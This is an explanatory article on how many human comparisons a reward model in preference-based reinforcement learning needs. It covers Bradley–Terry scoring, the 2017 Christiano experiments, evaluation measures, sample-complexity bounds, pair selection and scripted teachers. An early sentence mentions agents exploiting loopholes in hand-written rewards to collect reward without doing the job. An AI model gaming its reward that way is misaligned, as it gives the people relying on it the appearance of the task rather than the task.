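# How many human comparisons a reward model needs, and how learned representations change the number

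## How a reward model is trained from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as a robot's joint angles or the screen of a video game, and takes an action. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Each step receives a numerical reward, and training changes the policy to maximize the total reward.

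In a video game, the score can usually serve as the reward. Nobody has a good formula for tidying a table or answering a question politely, and the formulas that engineers do write tend to have loopholes that let the agent collect the reward without doing the job. But people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither program nor demonstrate, and preference-based reinforcement learning makes use of this. A labeller watches two segments, which are short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and says which is better. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such comparisons to score behaviour, and the agent trains on those scores instead of a hand-written reward. When the agent is a language model, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

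*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the method its modern form. Earlier experiments had also learned from rankings, but only on small problems, often with hand-coded descriptions of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with raw pixels as input. Their labellers, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, read a line or two of instructions for each task (such as "the robot should move to the right as fast as possible") and judged hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, each clip one to two seconds long. They could choose either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". The researchers left out the pairs marked "can't tell".

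### From answers to scores

The reward model gives each step of a segment a reward $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action, and the segment's score $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the sum of these. To get from scores to answers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance of preferring one item depends only on the gap between the two scores:

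$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference in points gives the odds of a win. Training then adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual answers as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

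$$L = -\sum \left[\, \mu \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the labeller chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if the labeller chose $\sigma^2$, and 0.5 for a tie.

If two segments have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the labeller does and 1.31 if not, in which case training changes the network's scores more strongly. With scores of 1.05 and 1.00, the probability is 0.51 and the loss is 0.67 or 0.72 depending on the answer. This prediction is so close to even odds that a single answer hardly tests it. Repeat answers help, but slowly. If labellers prefer the higher-scoring segment at a true rate of 0.73, about 20 answers put the expected share two standard errors above one half. At a true rate of 0.5125 (the 0.51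 above, before rounding), it takes about 6,400.

*PrefO2O* (2026), which carries preferences learned from stored data over to live training, still uses the formula's sum and the same kind of loss. The formula only approximates how people choose. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is clearly better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In their example, a car speeding towards a wall has lost no reward yet, while a car that has just scraped past the wall has lost a little. Summed reward therefore favours the car that is about to crash, but they suspect most people would prefer the one that got away.

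Knox and colleagues propose scoring a segment by its regret instead, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did on preferences they collected in a grid-world delivery task. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that a labeller may not know what the best actions would have been. Most of the literature still uses summed reward, and its label counts assume that labellers choose between segments roughly on that basis.

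### What a comparison leaves open

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every segment's score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the scores, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a mean of zero. This limitation is often harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if the labeller sees everything relevant and answers unlimited comparisons, the choice probabilities determine the total reward of every course of behaviour up to an added constant, which doesn't change the best policy.

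Adding a constant to the reward of every step is no longer harmless when episodes can end early. Knox and colleagues describe a maze in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length. But each step now has a reward of 1, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their tasks for a different reason, which is that the timing of an episode's end reveals what the task is.

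A labeller's mistakes help show how large the differences in reward are, because mistakes are more frequent when two rewards are close. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that the size of these differences can be recovered from unlimited answers with Bradley–Terry noise. Perfectly consistent answers reveal only the order of the rewards. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning a prize. A labeller who never errs ranks the prize above safety and safety above the loss whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. The proof by Skalse and colleagues requires unlimited repeat answers and noise of exactly the assumed form, and they concede that real data are unlikely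 to fit.

A comparison label also does not show how much each step contributed to a segment's score. Suppose a five-step segment has a score of 2.0. Each step may be worth 0.4, or the one step on which the robot regained its balance may be worth 2.0 and the others nothing. The label is the same either way. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out that the agent still trains on the rewards of single steps, which the labels do not determine, and they propose updating the policy on whole segments instead. In the ordinary method, repetition narrows the possible step rewards. Similar steps appear in many segments alongside different steps, and the network has to find rewards that fit all the comparisons together. With few comparisons there is little repetition, so the step rewards depend heavily on which steps the network treats as similar.

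Christiano and colleagues tried asking about single steps instead of clips on the robot tasks, but they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result. Labellers need time to understand what they are looking at, so very short clips waste their effort. The model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which labellers spent most of their effort watching the clip rather than working out what it showed.

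### The training loop

In its online form the method is a cycle:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores what it did.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from the store and puts them to a labeller.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, and the cycle starts again.

Christiano and colleagues ran these stages at the same time and collected labels faster at the start than later. They chose pairs by disagreement sampling, which meant training several copies of the reward model and asking people to compare the pairs on which the copies differed most.

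The first comparisons are hard to judge because an untrained agent moves aimlessly, which gives a labeller little basis for saying which of two stretches of behaviour is better. Christiano and colleagues used a quarter of their robot comparisons on such behaviour. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) added an initial stage in which the agent explores without any labels, seeking out states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first comparisons show more varied and more coherent behaviour. Lee and colleagues also rescored all of the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changed, so that old behaviour stayed usable.

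In the offline form, researchers fit the reward model once to a fixed set of labelled pairs, then train the policy with it, without repeating the cycle. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a large collection of preference pairs and a handful of expert demonstrations. The offline form is easier to organise, and two methods can learn from identical labels. But the policy may move on to behaviour that no labeller judged. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their questions at the start of training, the agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

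Developers usually train language models on human comparisons in two steps. They first train a reward model on people's choices between two responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some newer methods, such as SP3O, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

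### What "efficiency" counts

Papers in this field use "efficiency" for savings in the number of comparisons, the labeller's time, or the steps that the agent takes in its environment. A method can save on one without saving on the others. Lee and colleagues say that the 2017 method needs only a modest amount of feedback but too many environment steps. Christiano and colleagues used about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had asked people to judge whole trajectories, but less than ten times as much human time, because a short clip takes only seconds to judge. From here on, label efficiency means how good the reward model or the policy becomes for a given number of comparisons.

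All three quantities are on record in some form for the 2017 experiments. The 70-hour figure in the table comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper.

| Task | Comparisons | Labeller time | Experience in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | under an hour | about 70 hours of simulated time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | about an hour | 4 million frames |
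| Playing an Atari game, per game | 5,500 | about 5 hours | 50 million steps |

On eight standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task, each taking three to five seconds, were enough to come close to agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score because labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each human-labelled result comes from a single run with a single number of comparisons, so 700 and 5,500 are amounts that worked or partly worked, not necessarily minimums. The researchers did the labelling themselves for the backflip and the other new behaviours.

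Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method cut human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude, compared with having a person score everything the agent does. The size of the saving depends on the unit. In the Atari runs, people gave about one answer for every 9,000 steps, a saving of nearly four orders of magnitude. Measured in time, 50 million steps at fifteen a second make about 930 hours of play, against five hours of labelling, a saving of less than a factor of 200. Three orders of magnitude is a fair middle figure. The researchers also estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing, and concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for judgements of Pong but would not hold where the labeller has to be a surgeon, whose time costs far more.

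### How to tell whether a reward model is any good

The easiest way to evaluate a reward model is to measure its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of comparisons not used in training where the model gives the higher score to the item the labeller preferred. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tied score as half a success. Accuracy is the most common measure in work on language models because it requires no known reward and no policy training.

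Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 count as one correct pair, and so do scores of 1.05 and 1.00. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model is likely to produce, training the language model on those scores is very slow, however well they are ordered. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can be slower to train on than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proof of this result uses a simplified kind of policy, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the general point.

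When the true reward is known, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which ignores differences that don't change the best policy. In its experiments, the distance predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in unseen environments. But the true reward is known mainly in simulations, where a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons using that reward, can also replace the human labeller.

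The remaining measure is the performance of the trained policy, which is what people care about in the end but is also the hardest to interpret. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn that it depends on the training algorithm and on chance events in the environment as well as on the reward model. PEBBLE changes how the agent explores and reuses old experience, so a better final policy does not by itself show that the reward model learned more from each comparison. A policy can also do well when trained on a reward model that differs from the true reward. In the 2017 experiments, robots trained with 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher did slightly better than those trained with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that would bring reward later.

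### Pairs that people can tell apart and pairs that a model can

Two questions recur in research on getting more out of each comparison. One is whether an early representation lets a reward model tell similar segments apart. A representation, or embedding, is the vector a network uses to describe a segment before scoring it. The network can learn one from unlabelled behaviour, before anyone has compared any segments.

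A pair of segments is distinguishable if a labeller can tell which one is better, and separated if the model's representation places them far enough apart to give them different scores.

*S-EPOA* (2024) had labellers compare pairs of simulated robot clips with a known reward, and their answers matched the truth less often when the two totals were closer. Answers on close pairs are mostly noise, and a better network will not fix that. According to a proof in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), choice probabilities alone cannot show whether the difference in reward was small or the labeller was not paying much attention, because either can produce an even split.

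Reward models agree with human rankings less often on some tasks than on others. *Position* (2026), a position paper on reward models for robots, tested three models on pairs of robot attempts that people had ranked. The models agreed with the human order 72 to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects. On tool use, where people could also rank the pairs, the models agreed only 52 to 62% of the time, which is not far from guessing. The test used only final scores, so the fault may lie in the scoring and not in the representation.

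A representation that places two segments close together can keep the reward model from predicting a strong preference between them. Suppose that a segment's score can change by at most one unit for each unit of distance between vectors. If two segments' vectors lie 0.05 apart, their scores can differ by at most 0.05, so the model can't predict a preference stronger than about 0.51, even if every labeller prefers the same segment. More training can move the vectors apart, but that requires labels, and the early representation is supposed to reduce the number needed.

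The opposite mismatch is also possible. Two clips that differ only in motor torque may lie far apart in a representation built from states and actions but look identical to a labeller, so asking for a comparison wastes a question. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because nobody can see torque in a video.

The other question is whether a latent space, the space in which these vectors lie, reliably carries preferences from the source task, where people gave their answers, to a target task where they have given few or none. Comparisons alone give little assurance of this. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar comparisons connect. If labellers have only compared poems with poems and recipes with recipes, their answers do not determine how a poem should score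 against a recipe. Skalse and colleagues add that even unlimited comparisons leave open the reward of any event that cannot happen in the training environment. If the new setting consists largely of such events, the learned reward there depends mostly on the network's built-in tendencies to treat some things as alike. A shared latent space connects old and new behaviour by placing both in the same space, but only fresh comparisons on the target task, or a known reward there, can check whether people would agree with the placement.

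## Mathematical results on how many comparisons are needed

Proofs about the number of comparisons usually assume that the representation is already known. In the simplest case, the reward is linear in $d$ known features. Each segment has a vector $\phi(\sigma)$ of $d$ numbers, such as distance covered, energy used and number of falls, and its score is the weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(\sigma)$. Only the weights $w$ then have to be learned from the labels.

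### The information in one label

For a pair of segments, let $x = \phi(\sigma^1) - \phi(\sigma^2)$ be the difference between their feature vectors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers $\sigma^1$ with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$. Fitting the weights $w$ is therefore logistic regression on feature differences, as Shen, Sun and Ton point out in *Reviving The Classics* (2025).

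When the weights change slightly, the log-probability of a label $\mu$ (1 or 0, as in the cross-entropy loss) changes at the rate $(\mu-p)\,x$. The label has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of this slope multiplied by itself, which statisticians call the Fisher information, is

$$I(x) = p(1-p)\, x x^\top$$

The outer product $xx^\top$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that is non-zero only along the direction of $x$, so one label provides information about only one combination of the weights. Constraining every weight requires at least $d$ comparisons in different directions.

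Information from independent labels adds up. After $n$ comparisons the total is $nM$, where $M$ is the average information per label, and for large $n$ the errors in the fitted weights $\hat w$ have covariance $(nM)^{-1}$. In the units that $M$ provides, each of the $d$ directions contributes $1/n$ to the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat w - w)^\top M\, (\hat w - w)\right] \approx \frac{d}{n}$$

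The typical error is therefore on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Halving this error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error.

### Reward range, coverage and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version of this rate that does not rely on large samples. If the comparisons cover every direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the maximum-likelihood weights satisfy

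$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert_{\Sigma} \le C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa = 2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB}$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant. The feature vectors have length at most $L$ and $w$ has length at most $B$, so no score is larger than $LB$. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the data, so the left side is the typical error in the predicted score gap on pairs like those that labellers judged.

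The factor $\kappa$ equals $1/(p(1-p))$ for a pair with a score gap of $LB$, and it grows exponentially with the reward range. Raising $LB$ from 2 to 5 multiplies the number of labels in the bound by about 250. When one segment wins 99% of the time, nearly every label is the expected one and adds little information. But the bound applies this worst case to every pair, even though labels on closely matched pairs carry far more information.

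Because the error is an average over judged pairs, it can be small while the model is badly wrong about behaviour that nobody judged. Training a policy on the reward model favours any behaviour with a high score, whether or not anyone judged it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions in which the policy with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons labellers provide. This can happen when, for example, one action appears in a single comparison and wins it by luck. The fit then gives that action the highest score the limits allow, and thousands of comparisons between the other actions do not correct it.

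Their remedy is pessimism. The algorithm keeps all the weights that lie within the error bound and rates each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. For a rarely compared action, that value is far below the fitted score, so the policy stays away from it. The loss of the resulting policy is at most the error bound above multiplied by a coverage factor,

$$\left\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\left(\mathbb{E}[\phi(\pi^*)] - v\right) \right\rVert$$

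where $\mathbb{E}[\phi(\pi^*)]$ is the average feature vector of the best policy and $v$ is a reference vector of the analyst's choice. The factor is large if the best policy differs from the reference in ways that few comparisons tested. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage and enough data, no method can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They see their result as a reason for the usual penalty on a language model that drifts from its original version, since the penalty keeps it near responses that the data cover.

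### What a smaller representation saves

Suppose a segment has 1,000 features, but 50 combinations of them are enough to express the reward. With the same coverage and target error, using those combinations reduces the number of comparisons needed about twentyfold, for example from 100,000 to 5,000. This reduction is the mathematical argument for finding a compact representation before collecting any comparisons.

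If the 50 features cannot express the reward, some error remains however many labels are collected. For example, the features might not record whether the robot drops the cup it is carrying. Two segments that differ only in this respect then have the same vector, so the model predicts even odds. If labellers prefer the segment without the drop 90% of the time, the loss on such pairs stays at 0.69, although a model with a feature for the drop could reach 0.33.

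The smaller representation may still be better when labels are scarce. As a rough illustration, suppose the squared error is $d/n$, plus a constant 0.01 for the 50 features. With 1,000 comparisons, the error is then 0.06 for the 50 features and 1 for the full 1,000. The errors are equal at 95,000 comparisons, and beyond that the full set is better.

### Which pairs are worth a label

A large feature difference makes a label more informative, but it often also widens the score gap, which reduces $p(1-p)$. The best compromise depends on what the model has already learned.

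Suppose we know that faster is better, but not the size of the weight on speed. For a pair with a score gap of $u$, the information about that weight is proportional to $u^2 p(1-p)$.

| Score gap $u$ | How often the better segment wins | $u^2 p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives $u \tanh(u/2) = 2$, so information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better segment wins about 92% of the time. A pair with a gap of 0.05 provides about 1/700 as much information.

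The feature difference that produces this gap depends on the weight, which the labels are collected to estimate. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, a term that *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) applies to comparisons. In practice, researchers choose pairs in rounds, using the current estimate of the weights each time.

Near-ties become informative when the direction of the weights is unknown. Suppose the model gives speed and smoothness a weight of 1 each, but the trade-off between them is uncertain. If one segment is 3 units faster and 3 units less smooth than the other, the predicted score gap is zero, $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum of 0.25, and the information about the trade-off is $18 \times 0.25 = 4.5$. If both differences are only 0.1, the model again predicts a tie, but the information is 0.005. The best pairs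 here differ greatly in features but are nearly tied in score, because a small error in the weights would change the prediction a lot.

Choosing only predicted ties can therefore waste labels on near-duplicates, which people also often mislabel. Shen and colleagues instead look for the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the summed information matrix, a rule known as D-optimal design. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. The determinant is zero if all pairs test the same direction, so maximising it also spreads the batch over different directions. For a neural network, they use the output of the second-to-last layer as the feature vector.

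The results above assume that the labeller responds to the full score gap. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* multiplies the gap by an attention factor $\beta$, so telling which of two items is better takes on the order of $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$ labels for a true gap of $\delta$. If $\beta$ is one half, the 6,400 repeat answers calculated earlier for a gap of 0.05 become 25,600. An even split caused by inattention looks maximally uncertain but carries almost no information. Choosing pairs more cleverly helps with this only if it also makes the difference easier to notice.

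Developers of language models often build their pairs by generating $N$ responses, picking the best and pairing it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, in the version that can be solved exactly, the score gap learned from the data grows in proportion to $N$, so an estimation error is less likely to reverse the order of two responses. But a large $N$ also concentrates the comparisons on a few responses, and coverage of the rest can shrink exponentially. The paper recommends a large $N$ when labels are scarce. In one of its tests, where a reward model picked the best response, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$.

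Whether that reduces the labeller's work depends on how the labeller finds the best response. Pukdee and colleagues write that a knockout tournament needs at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 by pairwise choices takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 such pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the alternative. The advice makes more sense where a person can pick out the best of 16 at a glance, which Pukdee and colleagues suggest is possible with images.

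### Choosing pairs before anyone answers

The feature difference $x$ does not depend on the weights. Researchers can therefore choose pairs for good coverage before they have a single label. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an algorithm called REGIME:

1. The agent explores without labels until it has an accurate model of how the environment responds to actions.
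2. The algorithm repeatedly picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that the pairs chosen so far cover poorly.
3. The agent runs these policies, and labellers judge all the resulting pairs of trajectories.
4. The algorithm fits the weights and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward.

Labellers never have to wait for the agent between questions. The number of labels needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, with further factors for the length of an episode and the reward range. The complexity of the environment affects only the unlabelled exploration, not the number of labels.

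The $d^2$ is consistent with the $d$ in the bound of Zhu and colleagues, where coverage is a separate factor. That factor can be as large as $\sqrt{d}$ even for the best-spread comparisons, and including it turns $d$ into $d^2$. With $d^2$ scaling, going from 1,000 features to 50 would cut the bound on the number of labels 400-fold.

Because REGIME cannot identify lopsided pairs in advance, its bound contains $\kappa^2$, which grows exponentially with the largest total reward of a trajectory. Zhan and colleagues avoid this dependence on total reward in a variant where people compare single actions. The variant's bound depends instead on how much better one action can be than another when the agent acts optimally afterwards, which is often much less than the total reward. Christiano and colleagues found that labellers need some context before they can judge, but the analysis treats all labels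 as equally easy to give.

The same pairs of trajectories can serve many tasks, as long as each task's reward is linear in the same features, but labellers have to judge the pairs again for each new reward.

### Separate errors from unlabelled data and from comparisons

In the offline form of the method, researchers may have a large store of unlabelled behaviour and only a few comparisons. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, prove a bound with a separate term for each. With $N$ unlabelled trajectories and $K$ comparisons, the expected loss relative to the best policy is at most of the order of

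$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger \log(N|\mathcal{Q}||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}}_{\text{unlabelled data}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d_E \log(K|\Delta\mathcal{R}|)}{K(1-\gamma)}}}_{\text{comparisons}}$$

The coefficient $C^\dagger$ is high when the stored behaviour covers good policies poorly. The sizes $|\mathcal{Q}|$, $|\Pi|$ and $|\Delta\mathcal{R}|$ are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and reward differences. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to plan. The eluder dimension $d_E$, which replaces the number of features, is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which the earlier results never determine the next one.

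Suppose the unlabelled-data term is 0.1 and, with 100 comparisons, the comparison term is 0.2. Ignoring logarithmic factors, 10,000 comparisons would reduce the comparison term to 0.02. The total would still be 0.12, and more comparisons could not bring it below 0.1.

Unlabelled data help in this bound because they reveal how the environment works. Yang and colleagues argue that this knowledge shortens the effective planning horizon, and they connect it to their finding that about ten comparisons often suffice in offline tasks. But the set of candidate reward functions is fixed, so adding unlabelled data does not reduce $d_E$. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that a representation learned from unlabelled behaviour reduces the number of comparisons. It also applies to an idealised algorithm that tracks every reward function consistent with the labels, whereas the practical version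 uses a small set of networks.

### Richer representations when labellers disagree

In the example of the dropped cup, a richer representation could only help. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens when the labels come from people with different preferences. Let $\bar p$ be the average probability, over all labellers, that one response beats another. A representation may give several responses the same vector, and $\tilde p$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that it cannot tell apart. Let $\hat p$ be the reward model's prediction. The excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a predictor that knows $\bar p$ exactly, splits into two parts:

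$$L - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\Vert\, \tilde p)\right]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\Vert\, \hat p)\right]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a given probability predicts events than the true probability does. The embedding loss arises when the representation merges responses that people treat differently, and it falls as the representation becomes richer. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

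Pooled preferences can form a cycle even if each labeller is consistent. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would need a score gap of $\log 2$ for each pair, so the gaps around the cycle would add up to $3\log 2$, but they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three items the same score, with an agreement cost of 0.057 on each pair. If a poorer representation merges A and C, the merged item beats B half the time, because A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time. The cycle disappears and the agreement cost falls to zero, but the same 0.057 now counts as embedding loss.

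In this example the total is the same either way. More generally, a richer representation cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because a reward model can ignore the extra detail and reproduce any scores that a poorer representation allows. Yet in experiments by Dong and colleagues on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If each larger representation contains the smaller ones, that pattern must come from imperfect fitting, limited data or restrictions on the scores. A richer representation can raise the agreement cost, but this alone is not a reason to prefer a poorer one.

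Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the representation and the reward together would find the best balance. They analyse a loop that repeatedly fits both and then gives more weight to high-scoring responses. Each reweighting can raise or lower the embedding error and the frequency of circles, and the fitting does not control the direction of either change. The loop can settle only when every response left in the data has the same score, at which point the reward model no longer ranks anything. This result applies to repeated reweighting and does not show that joint training on a fixed set of comparisons fails.

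Uneven attention can produce circles even when everyone has the same values. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and a majority chooses the better item in every pair. But labellers notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences, so B beats C by a wide margin. If all three pairs are equally frequent, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, even with unlimited data. For small score gaps, the correct order returns once labellers judge A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The rule for choosing pairs can therefore change which reward the model learns as well as how fast it learns. The paper also reports circles beyond sampling noise in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models.

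### What changes with deep networks

A deep network's features are not known in advance. Zhu and colleagues treat everything below the last layer as fixed, but they note that OpenAI kept training those layers in InstructGPT, a language model that learned from human rankings. Choosing pairs by their last-layer vectors accounts for uncertainty about the final weights but not about the features, which may be the larger problem when there are few labels.

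*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) allows infinitely many features, provided that the importance of the $j$th feature falls at least as fast as $j^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now a decay rate. After $K$ comparisons, the average loss of the policies tried is at most of the order of $K^{-(\beta-1)^2/(2\beta(\beta+1))}$, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of features, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Under this bound, it takes about 6.6 times as many if $\beta$ is 10, and about 4,100 times as many if $\beta$ is 2. These are upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower, but the bound depends strongly on how smooth the reward is.

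A modest departure from linearity can require even more data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-step tasks in which the reward is a non-linear function of a weighted sum of $d$ features. An agent that sees the reward of each step can learn a good policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but one that sees only the total reward needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$. Comparisons of whole trajectories are even weaker feedback than totals. The paper also proves that the number of comparisons stays manageable for general reward functions if a single distribution of data can cover everything that the candidate policies might do.

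The other main assumption is that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the right kind of score. If people judge by regret, miss relevant differences or disagree with one another, collecting more labels brings the fitted reward closer to one that may still rank behaviour wrongly.

The bounds also don't give a number of labels for a real task, because their constants are unspecified and nobody knows what value to use for $d$. The number of weights in the network is far too large. Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on 700 robot comparisons, and those models had many more than 700 weights. The useful value is some smaller effective dimension that depends on how the network represents behaviour, and so far researchers have had to estimate by experiment how much learned representations reduce the number of labels needed.

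## Simulation experiments on choosing which pairs to label

Testing a rule for choosing pairs takes many training runs, and each run needs its own set of comparisons labelled. Testing one rule on one task with ten runs of 2,000 comparisons each requires 20,000 answers, or about 22 hours of labelling at four seconds per answer. Most researchers therefore use a scripted teacher instead of human labellers.

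### Scripted teachers and their faults

The simplest scripted teacher adds up the true reward of each segment and picks the higher total. It never makes a mistake, and it notices differences of any size. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around a more fallible version, with two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Their teacher handles each pair as follows:

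1. If neither segment's total reward reaches a threshold, the teacher skips the pair.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws an answer from the Bradley–Terry model, with the score gap multiplied by a constant $\beta$. It can also give earlier steps less weight, multiplying a reward $k$ steps before the end by $\gamma^k$.
4. It reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$.

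Each named teacher has at most one fault, so that researchers can see its effect separately.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$ | always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | errs more often on close pairs |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | refuses pairs in which both segments are poor |
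| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | gives the last 10 of 50 steps about 65% of the weight |

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Both learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. On Quadruped, the harder walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, possibly because a firm answer on a nearly equal pair pushes the two scores further apart than they should be.

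A scripted teacher is well suited to comparing methods because it answers instantly, applies the same rule to every method, and allows results to be checked against the true reward. But it doesn't show how long a person would need to compare a pair, or whether a person could see the difference at all. The Mistake teacher is as likely to be wrong on an obvious pair as on a close one, whereas the human errors in S-EPOA were concentrated on close pairs. Most scripted teachers also judge by summed reward. Reward models are built on the assumption that people do the same, and in these experiments that assumption is true by construction.

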